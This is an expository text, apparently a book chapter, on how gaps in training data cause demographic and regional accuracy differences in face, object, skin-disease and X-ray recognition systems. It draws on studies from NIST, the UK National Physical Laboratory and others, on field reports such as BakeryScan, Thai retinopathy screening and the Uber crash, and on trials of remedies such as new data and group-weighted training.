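NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page whose tables date from March 2025, discusses false negatives and false positives separately. False negatives depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and a camera at the wrong height can photograph a very tall or short person at an awkward angle. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and NIST still lists under-representation in the training data as one possible reason.

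To measure false positives, NIST compares high-quality portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It uses a single threshold for each program, set so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall are false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives one program's results for men aged 20 to 35. The program falsely matched pairs of men born in Poland in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 3,700 for pairs born in India, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana.

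The gaps have persisted even though the technology has improved greatly. Grother describes searches of a database of 12 million people in which programs found his 2004 portrait from a photograph taken in full profile ten years later. He says a good recent program will always find a person who is in the database, provided the photographs are recent enough, unaltered and of reasonable quality. His caveats include twins, partly covered faces and demographics. In one of his examples, searching for an East Asian woman who was not in the database still returned someone about 1 time in 16. His slide gives a false match rate of about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

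In a database search, the makeup of the database also affects the false positive rate, because a person is more likely to resemble someone in it if it holds many people of the same group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, cites a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, this difference alone would make the rate about 3.4 times as high. The program itself would then account for the remaining factor of about 60.

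For West African women, correcting for the number of people in the database widens the gap instead. In one example from the slides, their rate was 19 times that of European women, though the database had only 10,675 West African women. Per person in the database, the factor would be about 50. These estimates are rough because some people had more photographs in the database than others. In another case from the slides, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the photographs don't make gaps of this size unavoidable.

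### Searches of the UK police database

British police forces search some 19 million photographs of people taken into custody about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The test, described in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), avoided several of the problems that complicate other comparisons.

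The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras. Everyone posed for the same kinds of picture, including custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies. The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Neither an uneven database nor different cameras could therefore produce a gap in accuracy between groups.

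Without a threshold, the police software, made by Cognitec, listed the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it also returns names when the person searched for isn't in the database. The next table gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the share that wrongly returned someone when the person was not.

| Threshold | Found: White | Found: Asian | Found: Black | Wrong match: White | Wrong match: Asian | Wrong match: Black |
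|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong matches was about 100 times as high for Asian people as for White people, and higher still for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). At a threshold of 0.90 there were no wrong matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 2% of the Asian people.

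These figures help to separate the effect of the threshold from the software's ability to tell people apart. If the police could set a different threshold for each group, a threshold of 0.85 for Asian people would find 99.2% and make 0.2% wrong matches, close to the results for White people at 0.80. Most of the gap between these two groups therefore comes from using one threshold for both. No threshold in the table brings the results for Black people as close. At 0.85 the software finds a smaller share of them than it finds of White people at 0.80, and still makes more wrong matches. The smallest rates are based on only a few searches, so the comparison is approximate. In practice the police have to use one threshold, because the software has no information about who is in the photograph it is trying to match.

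The Home Office says the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time at the threshold police use. In the laboratory's results, rates that high occur only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where wrong matches are most uneven across demographic groups. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Officers check each result by eye before acting on it, but the laboratory did not test how many wrong matches they catch.

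Who the police search for also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory estimated who would be returned as the best match, at a threshold of 0.70, when the person sought was not in the database. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 29% of these wrong matches would be White men and 9% would be Black women, who account for only about 1% of arrests in the six groups.

The report shows that the gap isn't due to an uneven database or to different cameras. It can't connect the gap to missing faces, because it contains nothing about the photographs on which Cognitec trained its software. Newer software suggests that the gap can be reduced. The laboratory also tested a replacement from another company, Idemia, with similar photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the replacement can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between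 groups. In the trade publication Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec claims that later versions of its own software had much less bias.

### Soap, beds and household income

The same method works for objects. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, labeled with each household's country and monthly income. The incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

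In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested six publicly available recognition systems, most of them commercial, on photographs of objects from richer and poorer homes in different countries. They counted an answer as correct if the object was among the system's top five labels. All six systems were substantially more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was also about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

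The researchers could not see the companies' training data, but they found that most pictures in well-known public collections came from Europe and North America. The systems' errors were consistent with that imbalance. Dish soap is often a bottle of liquid in rich countries and a bar in poor ones, and the systems tended to mistake the bar for food. If every soap in the training set is a bottle, a bar of soap is an unseen subtype. The systems also failed on familiar objects in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

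By 2023, networks were scoring far higher on the usual tests. Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 of them on two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world (*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, 2023). As ImageNet scores rose, scores on standard robustness tests rose 2.5 times as much as scores on the household photographs. Accuracy gaps between regions were almost three times as large for the best networks as for the weakest.

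The accuracy gap between regions can widen even when accuracy improves in all of them. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% in one region and from 35% to 65% in another, the gap grows from 5 points to 15. Richards and colleagues found differences of 7 to 20 points between regions even for CLIP. When they retrained only a network's last layer on more representative photographs, the regional gap shrank by more than two thirds. As with the new breeds of dog in the ImageNet experiments, much of the loss in accuracy came from the last layer. The smaller gap after retraining is better evidence that missing data contributes to the gap than the original gap alone, because the researchers changed the training data and kept the same test photographs.

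The photographs from poorer homes differ in other ways. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same object. They noted differences in pose, size, style and type, and whether something blocked the view. The accuracy gaps were most closely associated with texture, blocked views and dark lighting. A difference in texture may mean that the training data lacked that variety of the object, such as a clay stove. Dark lighting is a problem of image quality, which more photographs of clay stoves would not solve.

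Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Dollar Street labels many things by their use, so a straw mat on which someone sleeps is labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has named the object correctly but may still be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds two labels to these pictures, one for the object's function ("object used for sleeping") and one for the object itself ("straw mat"). With both, a researcher can tell whether a system failed to recognise the mat or merely used a different word. DeVries and colleagues had no such labels, so they probably counted some correct answers as wrong, and more of them for poor homes.

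### Skin disease on light and dark skin

In medicine, researchers can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a laboratory test. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin growths from Stanford's clinics for *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*. A biopsy had established whether each growth was cancerous. They matched patients with the darkest skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) to patients of the same sex with the lightest skin (types I and II) who had similar diagnoses, ages and photograph dates.

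The researchers tested three systems that estimate how likely a growth is to be malignant. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless growth. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The three systems had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 in earlier tests, but they scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on the Stanford photographs.

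| System | Types I and II | Types V and VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Each of these groups had fewer than 50 cancers, so any single score could be off by about 0.1. But all three systems did worse on dark skin, and one did no better than guessing. Their scores also fell on uncommon diseases, some of which may have been absent from a system's training data.

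The design rules out several other explanations for the gap. Biopsies removed most label error from the test, and matching made the mix of diseases similar in both groups. AUC compares scores directly, without a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold couldn't have caused the gap. One system, HAM10000, was trained on a public dataset of the same name, made up of pictures from clinics in Austria and Australia, where most patients have light skin. Those pictures were close-ups taken through a skin microscope, while the Stanford ones were ordinary clinical photographs. That difference may explain part of the system's overall drop in performance, but not why it performed even worse on dark skin.

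Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the systems by training them further on some of the new photographs, and tested them on others. This closed the gap between light and dark skin. The photographs of dark skin therefore contained enough information, but the systems had not learned to use it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also adapted the systems to Stanford's cameras and patients, which probably explains some of the overall improvement.

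The study found that dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin. Developers often use such judgements to label training pictures, so a system trained on many pictures of dark skin could still learn more wrong answers about it than about light skin.

### X-rays from other hospitals

A system can also fail on patients much like those it trained on when they are at a different hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the networks themselves, so they knew which hospitals were missing from the training data. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse at a hospital outside its training data.

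One network was trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sites and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers attributed much of the inflated score at the training sites to the difference in how common pneumonia was there. It appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia, while the National Institutes of Health supplied about eight in ten of those without it.

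A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than the others would have had an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the X-rays, so a network could easily learn to score them this way. The hospital was a shortcut, like the boulder in front of the camera trap, and it didn't help with X-rays from Indiana.

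When a test set pools hospitals where a disease is common with hospitals where it is rare, recognising the hospital is enough to raise the AUC, even though AUC doesn't change if the disease becomes more common in a single hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by choosing X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other. The networks' scores rose on held-out X-rays from those two sites but not on X-rays from Indiana. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could show that the difference in disease frequency was a cause of the gap between the scores at the two sites and in Indiana.

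Many other systems lose accuracy at new hospitals. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed published tests of 86 radiology algorithms on patients from outside the institutions that had supplied the training data. Performance fell for 70 of them, or 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the 86 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients or radiologists who define a disease differently. Most of the original studies did not separate these possible causes, so the review does not show why performance fell. The sample also includes only algorithms that developers or users chose to test elsewhere and publish results for, so it may not represent the algorithms in use.

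Training on a broader range of images and text has not removed the differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested vision-language models on chest X-rays from five collections in different parts of the world. The models missed disease more often than radiologists did in groups such as women and Black patients, and missed it more often still in Black women. The comparison with radiologists makes it less likely that these patients' X-rays were harder to read. The threshold for reporting disease remains a possible cause, because lowering it would find more of the missed disease, but it would also produce more false alarms among healthy patients.

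## Reports of failures in use

In the comparisons between hospitals, researchers had a diagnosis for every X-ray and could count the errors. When a system is used in a shop, a clinic or a car, usually nobody checks every answer. Outsiders learn of failures from the maker, from people who watch the system at work, or from investigators after an accident. These reports cover conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, but the failures they describe tend to involve several problems at once, which may or may not include missing training data.

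### A pastry recogniser in Japanese bakeries

BakeryScan is a real system that does the same job as the invented bakery classifier. BRAIN, a small software company in Hyogo Prefecture, Japan, developed it with the University of Hyogo and has sold it since 2013. The customer's tray goes under a camera at the till, and a screen shows the name and price of each item within a second or two.

The bakeries that want such a system also make its task difficult. BRAIN's *パン画像識別システム* (2017) describes shop trials in which offering 100 kinds of bread instead of 30 raised sales from the same floor area by half, and unwrapped bread sold three times as well as wrapped. A profitable bakery therefore sells many kinds of bread, without packaging that could carry a barcode. Some kinds look much alike from above, such as the breads topped with carbonara sauce, with ham and corn, or with shredded potato. Items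 of the same kind can also look noticeably different, because dough rises and browns unevenly.

BakeryScan is hand-engineered, meaning that people chose what it measures in a photograph, whereas a neural network learns its own features. *A Study of Image Segmentation for Bread Recognition* (Miyoshi, Morimoto and Fujii, 2011) describes an early version from the University of Hyogo. This version reduced each picture to 80 numbers for shape, colour and texture. For each kind of bread, it found the combinations of these numbers that varied least between items, and it assigned a new item to the kind whose stable combinations the item fitted best. For example, if buns of one kind vary in colour but are always round, their roundness counts for more than their colour.

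The researchers tested this method on 500 items from one shop, ten each of 50 kinds, photographed from directly above in even light. The first guess was right for 96.2% of the items, and one of the first three guesses was right for 99.0%. With an older method of measuring colour, which divided each item into three rings, the first guess had been right for 86.2%. The 96.2% may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared several ways of dividing the pictures by colour and kept the one that did best on the same 500 items. They wrote that a more reliable test would need more items and the changing light of a real shop.

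James Somers described the use of BakeryScan in real shops in a 2021 New Yorker article, *The Pastry A.I. That Learned to Fight Cancer*. The company said the system reached about 98% accuracy on some fifty kinds of pastry under controlled conditions. In the shops, the light changed, items touched each other, and a new kind of pastry appeared as often as every week.

Other published figures are similar. *AI for the Pastry Aisle*, a profile by Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO based on a 2016 interview, gives about 97% after a period of use. Resona Foundation's award notice, *パン画像識別システム BakeryScan*, gives 98%, and Kansai Tech to Biz Network's promotional sheet, *学習機能を付加した『画像識別システム』*, gives 98.9%. These are product claims without the counts and test conditions that Miyoshi and colleagues reported, so the differences between them mean little. If errors were independent, a system that identified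 98% of items correctly would get all five items on a tray right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), leaving a cashier to correct about one tray in ten.

Changing light and touching items cause problems with familiar products, and BRAIN dealt with them partly by engineering. According to its slides, the light in a shop changes with the season, the weather and the hour. The system lights the tray from below, corrects for how dark the crust is, and uses a patented method to separate items that touch. These measures make the pictures more alike before the recognition step, so if they work, a shop owner wouldn't have to photograph every bun at every hour of the day.

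BakeryScan has trouble recognising a new pastry at first because it has no examples of it. According to company figures that Somers reported, it recognised a new kind about 40% of the time after one example, 90% after five, and nearly always after twenty. A shop that sold 40 of the new pastry a day could collect twenty examples by the middle of the first day if the cashier labelled each one.

These figures come closer than most reports from use to showing that missing data caused the failures, because the till and software stay the same while the number of examples grows, much as in the experiments that withheld dog breeds or zebras. But they are a company's claims, not results from an independent trial. The number of examples needed probably depends on the product. A bright green melon bun should need fewer than a third kind of bean bread that differs from the other two only in its beans.

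Takitsubo reports in *AI bakeries know what you are buying for instant check-out*, a 2019 newspaper article, that the finished prototype could not identify every item correctly. BRAIN then stopped pursuing perfect accuracy and left some decisions to the cashier. The screen outlines each item in green when the system's confidence is high, yellow when it is low and red when there is none. According to *AI 活用によるレジ省力化*, a case sheet from the business federation Kankeiren, the cashier touches a yellow item and picks the right product from pictures of similar ones. The system adds this choice to its training data.

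But a new pastry that closely resembles an old one could get a green outline and the old one's price. BRAIN's slides don't give the share of wrong answers that are outlined in green, so a shop owner can't tell from them how many errors reach the customer's bill.

Correcting an item marked yellow requires a cashier who knows the products, but one of BakeryScan's selling points is that new part-time staff can work at the till without learning a hundred names. If a new employee picks the wrong name for an unfamiliar bun, the system learns from a wrong example. This probably matters most in the first hours after a product goes on sale, when there are few correct examples to outweigh the wrong one.

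Shops bought the system despite these problems. BRAIN had sold about 200 by February 2017, and Takitsubo reported that it was in use at 400 outlets of the Anderson Group and at other bakeries. A company profile from Hyogo Prefecture lists a "New BakeryScan" among BRAIN's current products, and the older accuracy figures may not apply to that version.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Asking for help takes a bakery cashier a few seconds, but in medicine it can have much more serious consequences for a patient. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google developed a neural network to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2019) reports a test of the network on more than 25,000 photographs from Thailand. The network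 found 97% of the cases that a specialist should see, while the human graders found 74%.

That test included only photographs clear enough to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines the network in everyday use, based on observations of nurses at work in 11 Thai clinics and interviews with them. In the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the system rejected 393 (21%) without grading them.

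The observers saw that many of the pictures were poor because the screening rooms were too bright. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera photograph more of the retina, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system rejected pictures with blurred or dark patches, even when a nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was refused had to see an eye specialist at another hospital on another day. Many had to travel far and lose a day's pay, and the specialist might then find nothing wrong. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and some discouraged patients from joining the study for fear it would cause them needless hardship.

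A rough calculation shows how much the earlier test left out. Suppose the refused photographs were as likely as the others to show disease, and the network still found 97% of the cases in the photographs it accepted. It would then identify about

0.79 × 0.97 = 77%

of the cases by itself. The patients in the refused photographs would not go undiagnosed, provided they made the journey to the specialist.

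Google's designers had deliberately set a strict standard so that the system would not guess from a bad picture. The refusals were therefore not wrong labels. Beede and colleagues showed that the clinics produced worse photographs than the system required, but they did not trace the refusals to gaps in the training data. Training on more pictures from dim rooms might have allowed the system to accept some of these photographs, but in others the damage may not have been visible.

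The researchers later changed the rules so that specialists could review refused photographs before deciding whether the patient had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial at nine Thai clinics, in which the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The network remained usable in Thailand despite the difficulties of 2018 and 2019, though a clinic would still want to know how many of its photographs the system would refuse.

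### Cars and unexpected obstacles

A self-driving car can't wait for a person to check what it has recognized. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. That left some 110 metres, and firm braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in about 30 metres.

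But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and used the label to predict her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane as likely to continue along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions for this prediction, even though they showed that she was walking steadily across the road.

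The NTSB found that the software's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to prevent needless braking after false alarms. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her.

The NTSB's findings on Herzberg's death concern the design of the software and the way Uber ran its tests. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Herzberg's appearance may well have contributed to the changing labels, if the training data had few people with bicycles in such places. More photographs of them might have made the labels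 more consistent, but wouldn't have removed the one-second delay or made the software keep Herzberg's earlier positions.

Uber later ran revised software on the sensor recordings from the crash. The company told investigators that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. If so, the recordings contained enough information to identify her as a pedestrian. The company had changed several parts of the software, so the rerun can't show how much any one change mattered.

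Less is public about a recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some versions could let a car hit chains, gates and similar barriers across a road. Waymo had already installed a corrected version.

Chains across a road are rare in ordinary traffic, so a shortage of training examples could plausibly explain the failure. A thin chain may also be hard for the sensors to detect, or the software may have detected the barrier and misjudged whether the car could pass. The recall shows a defect in how the software handled these barriers, but it is not evidence that the training data lacked them.

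### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known report of this kind of failure is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network on photographs of forests, some with hidden tanks. The network correctly labels every photograph in a held-out set, but when the Pentagon tries it on new pictures, it does no better than chance. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

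Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story from 1992 onwards but traces none of them to a primary source. Writers who tell the story either cite one another or admit that they can't say where it came from. If true, it would be a good example of a test set that shares a flaw with the training set.

The versions also contradict each other. In 1992, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Many later writers reversed this. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, said in 2011 that the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2012 textbook, the network relies on the angle of the shadows, which differed because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch. In other versions, the photographs show American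 and Russian tanks, or real and plywood tanks. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

Some of these differences change the lesson. In several versions, the network fails as soon as the researchers test it on photographs they had held back, which would be ordinary overfitting. In others, it passes that test and fails only on pictures from a new source, as the bakery model does in another region.

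Branwen suggests that the tank story grew out of a question raised at a talk. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk about such a system around that time. He recalled saying that the picture with tanks was plainly taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

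There is no record of anyone confirming Fredkin's suspicion. If he was talking about the Philco-Ford system, he was probably wrong, because the group's processing removed differences in overall brightness between pictures. The secrecy would have made it hard for the group to correct a rumour. This account of the rumour's origin is a reconstruction, since nobody has established which talk Fredkin attended, but it shows how a reasonable question could become a reported failure as people retold it.

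A newer story has also changed in the retelling. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. They had trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the flaw when software showed them which parts of a picture the network had used. A year later, a writer retold the story as if the flaw had been an accident.

Branwen concludes more broadly that biased collections of photographs are a real problem, but not an especially common or serious one. If they often made systems useless, he argues, people would have many real examples to cite and wouldn't need a legend. He also points out that developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures at random, which makes this shortcut unlikely. In older experiments that applied a recogniser to another collection of photographs, accuracy dropped but not to zero.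 One car recogniser's accuracy, for instance, fell from 57% to 36%.

Branwen is right about brightness and right that the tank story is not evidence. His argument from the shortage of examples is weaker, because companies have little reason to publish their failures and many users have no way to notice one. A system can also do harm without becoming useless. The pneumonia network that relied on the source hospital still did better than guessing in Indiana, but much worse than its test score suggested. Branwen himself cites a documented shortcut, in which an older type of image classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs.

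A well-documented report can establish that a failure happened. The NTSB had the car's own records, so there is no serious doubt about how the software labelled Herzberg. But one crash can't show how often the software mislabelled people in the road. To work that out, investigators would need to know how many people the car had encountered in similar positions and how the software had labelled each of them. Beede and colleagues could calculate a rejection rate because they counted the accepted photographs as well as the rejected ones, though their figure describes only the 11 clinics they studied.

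Finding the cause of a failure takes evidence beyond the report. An investigator with access to the training data could search it for objects and settings like those in the failure. If there were none, their absence would be only a plausible cause until the developer retrained the system with such examples and tested it on a recording of the original failure.

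## Trials of remedies

Retraining a model on the kinds of examples it lacked can fix its failures and also test what caused them. If the failures disappear and nothing else has changed, the missing data was probably the cause. Two dermatology systems stopped failing on dark skin after fine-tuning on photographs of it, but these came from the same clinics as the test photographs, so skin tone was not the only thing that changed in the training data. To avoid collecting new photographs, developers have also tried changing how they train the model on existing ones or letting it decline to answer.

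### Photographs from missing regions

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people around the world to photograph everyday things. The collection has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six regions. CLIP correctly identified 85.8% of the pictures from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. For fences, the figures were over 88% and 60%.

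For their training trial, they took a ResNet-50 that had learned its features from unlabelled pictures and trained only its last layer. One version learned from 38,353 ImageNet pictures. The other learned from the same number, but 29,820 of them came from the new collection. Because the totals were equal, a gain had to come from which pictures the network saw and not from how many. These are the results on held-out pictures from the new collection:

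| Region | ImageNet only | With the new pictures | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 | 64% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 | 63% |
| Americas (Central and South) | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 | 65% |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 | 67% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 | 59% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 | 61% |

The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But accuracy on European pictures also rose by 20 points, and errors fell by the largest proportion in Europe. Missing regions can't explain that improvement, because ImageNet already had plenty of pictures from Western Europe. A likelier cause is that the training and test pictures followed the same instructions, which asked for a single, well-lit object filling at least a quarter of the frame. The new pictures looked so different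 from ImageNet's that a simple classifier could identify a picture's collection 96.0% of the time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They added pictures from one region at a time and found that accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe, and was still rising there when the pictures ran out. They also tested both versions on Dollar Street, whose photographers had followed different instructions. On the 13 kinds of object that the two collections share, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on hand soap rose from 49% to 65% and on light fixtures from 36% to 63%, but on dustbins it fell from 76% to 68%. The overall gain of 9 points is a better measure of how much adding the missing varieties helped than the average gain of 21 points on the collection's own test.

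A small set of photographs from the place of use can train a model as well as a set many times larger from elsewhere. In another comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a model on 250 Dollar Street pictures and tested it on the rest of Dollar Street. They needed 3,000 of their own pictures to match its accuracy. When they tested on their own pictures instead, a model trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures of the shared objects was less accurate than one trained on 250 of theirs. So the bakery's owner would probably do better to photograph a few hundred items at the new tills than to buy thousands of pastry pictures from elsewhere.

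The pictures in the new collection cost $1.08 each, about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time. Choosing what to photograph was harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding out which objects look different around the world requires a collection that already covers the world. They searched two existing collections for tags whose pictures varied between regions, so they could not pick an object that nobody had tagged. The wording of requests also mattered, as workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until the researchers explained that any cooking surface counted.

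Collecting more data closes the gaps that somebody has noticed. Once a bakery's owner knows that the training data lacks custard tarts, the staff can bake 20 and photograph them in an afternoon. They can't do this for a pastry they have never heard of. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out that there can be infinitely many unfamiliar inputs, so no developer could train on them all.

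### More weight for rare groups

A network may learn too little from the kinds of pictures that are rare in its training set. In Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto scenes, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried to make the network learn more from those 56 pictures without adding any.

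In ordinary training, those 56 have about 1% of the weight. Group-weighted training divides the pictures into groups and works on whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise the average penalty over all pictures

group-weighted training: minimise the highest of the groups' average penalties

Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The training program gives each group a weight and multiplies the effect of each picture on the network by its group's weight. After every step, the program raises the weights of groups with high penalties.

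This did nothing at first on a second task, telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either kind of training. The networks had memorised nearly every training picture, blond men included, so no group had much penalty left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either by penalising large weights in the network or by stopping training early. With the best settings for each method, they got these results on test pictures:

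| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, group-weighted | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

Group-weighted training lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points and raised accuracy on the worst group by 28 to 41 points. A simpler method, training the network on each group equally often, did almost as well, with 88.0% and 83.3% accuracy on the worst groups.

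Both networks in each row learned from the same photographs, so most of the failure came from how ordinary training used the rare pictures. The training set did contain waterbirds on land, so a developer who concluded from the 63.7% that it had none would have been wrong.

Group-weighted training requires knowing the groups beforehand. Someone has to suspect that the background matters and then record it for every training picture, though the finished model doesn't need this information to classify new pictures. A group without any training pictures has no penalty to weight, so the method could help the bakery with a croissant shape that appears 56 times in its training set, but not with one that never appears.

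### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Researchers have designed many training methods to help networks handle settings absent from the data. These methods typically use several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and push the network towards features that work in all of them. Researchers hope these features will also work on a source left out of training, such as sketches.

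Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven collections, including the camera-trap photographs. They left one source at a time out of training and tested the networks on it. They tried 20 random choices of settings, such as how fast the network learns, for every method and picked the best using held-out pictures from the training sources. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

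Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the sources left out. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, and group-weighted training 65.5%. On the camera traps, ordinary training scored 47.2% and the best method 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results for specialised methods on several of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, random changes to the training pictures and careful tuning. Some gains in earlier papers may have come from comparing a new method with a weak version of ordinary training.

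The poor result for group-weighted training is consistent with its success on Waterbirds, where the training set had some pictures of every group in the test. In this trial, the training set had no pictures from the tested source, so there was nothing to give more weight to.

One specialised method did much better when the researchers chose its settings using labelled pictures from the missing source. On a collection of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes from source to source, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training tuned the same way. When the researchers tuned both on the training sources alone, each scored about 52%. A developer with labelled pictures from the new setting could also simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly think the easiest solution for cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set.

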